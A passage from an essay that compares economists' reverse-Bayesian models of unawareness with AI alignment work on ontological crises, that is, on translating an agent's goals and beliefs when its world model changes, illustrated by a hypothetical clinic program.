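This difference could explain why alignment researchers would find the economists' method unhelpful even if they knew it well. An observer who inferred the system's utilities from its choices would describe its goal accurately, but the goal would be the wrong one.

The contrast is weaker than it looks. Karni and Vierø don't accept whatever the agent wants after a discovery, since their axiom of invariant risk preferences preserves some of its old attitudes. Designers don't always want the old goal to survive unchanged either, as the case of recovery with lasting fatigue showed. Both sides want to preserve some old attitudes and revise others, and they differ mainly in whose judgement decides which.

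### Timing

De Blanc's paper appeared in May 2011. Karni and Vierø's first paper has a working-paper number from December 2010 but did not reach a journal until 2013, so de Blanc could easily have missed it. However, economists had been publishing models of unawareness since the 1990s. Karni and Vierø dated the version with 24 references September 2012, sixteen months after de Blanc's paper appeared, but few economists are likely to have seen de Blanc's paper by then.

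Timing can't explain why the later works rarely cite the other literature. *Embedded Agency* came out six years after Karni and Vierø's article, and Steele and Stefánsson's book ten years after de Blanc's paper. When Wentworth and Lorell asked in 2025 how scientists could choose concepts that would still make sense in theories nobody had thought of yet, economists and philosophers had been debating reverse Bayesianism for more than a decade.

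The problem can still look new to people who know decision theory well. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (December 2025) uses the term "model revision" for changes in the definition of the state of the world itself, and describes how AI agents should update their beliefs after such changes as an open issue. It is open in that no rule has general support, but reverse Bayesianism is a candidate, and its critics have already found many of the cases that any other rule would have to deal with.

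### What each side could use

Alignment researchers would gain a theory of how to get from the old model's credences to the new model's, a step that de Blanc skips. An error in this step can matter as much as an error in translating the goal. If the clinic's program values dormancy correctly but assigns it ten times too high a probability, it may still choose the wrong drug.

They could also use Steele and Stefánsson's account of planning. Organizations that face unfamiliar decisions sometimes pick the few factors that matter most and combine their extreme values into scenarios. Climate researchers, for example, have built emissions scenarios from different assumptions about population and technology. Steele and Stefánsson interpret this as an attempt to cover all the possibilities coarsely, so that later discoveries refine them without changing the probability ratios. Ideally, the discoveries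 would not change the value assigned to each coarse outcome either.

The clinic's designers could have done the same with two factors, whether the symptoms go and whether the infection goes. These make four outcomes:

| | Infection goes | Infection stays |
|---|---|---|
| Symptoms go | full recovery | dormancy |
| Symptoms stay | lasting damage | still ill |

The table includes dormancy although nobody has seen a case of it, so the designers could have given it a utility before the program prescribed a drug. The method would not have revealed memory loss, which depends on neither factor. The method reduces the number of surprises that require translating the goal but can't remove them all.

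Economists and philosophers would gain from the alignment literature a way to handle cases where the old outcomes disappear. Steele and Stefánsson note that people may sometimes replace their concepts instead of adding to them, as in the scientific revolutions Thomas Kuhn described, and suspect that such learning may lie beyond the scope of decision theory. De Blanc's translation map is a crude tool for this case, and Wentworth and Lorell's theorem gives conditions under which an old concept must have a counterpart in a new theory.

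This could matter for long-term contracts. Suppose an insurer promises to pay if a patient is still infected after a year, and doctors may have a better theory of the disease by then. If two tests each reveal the infection almost perfectly, and their results are otherwise unrelated, then any new theory that predicts and explains the same results must contain enough information to settle the claim. If "infected" depends on a doctor's overall impression, the theorem does not guarantee this.

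Economists have also partly answered a question that alignment researchers left open. *Embedded Agency* points out that people's values concern everyday things such as friends and houses, not atoms, so the values can survive a revolution in physics. In a footnote, Demski and Garrabrant say they would like to be able to explain what happens to values when the everyday level itself changes radically. A new outcome such as dormancy is a mild case of such a change, and Dietrich's rule for utilities covers it. But the rule doesn't restrict the new utilities when no outcome survives, so economists would still need to answer the question for that case.
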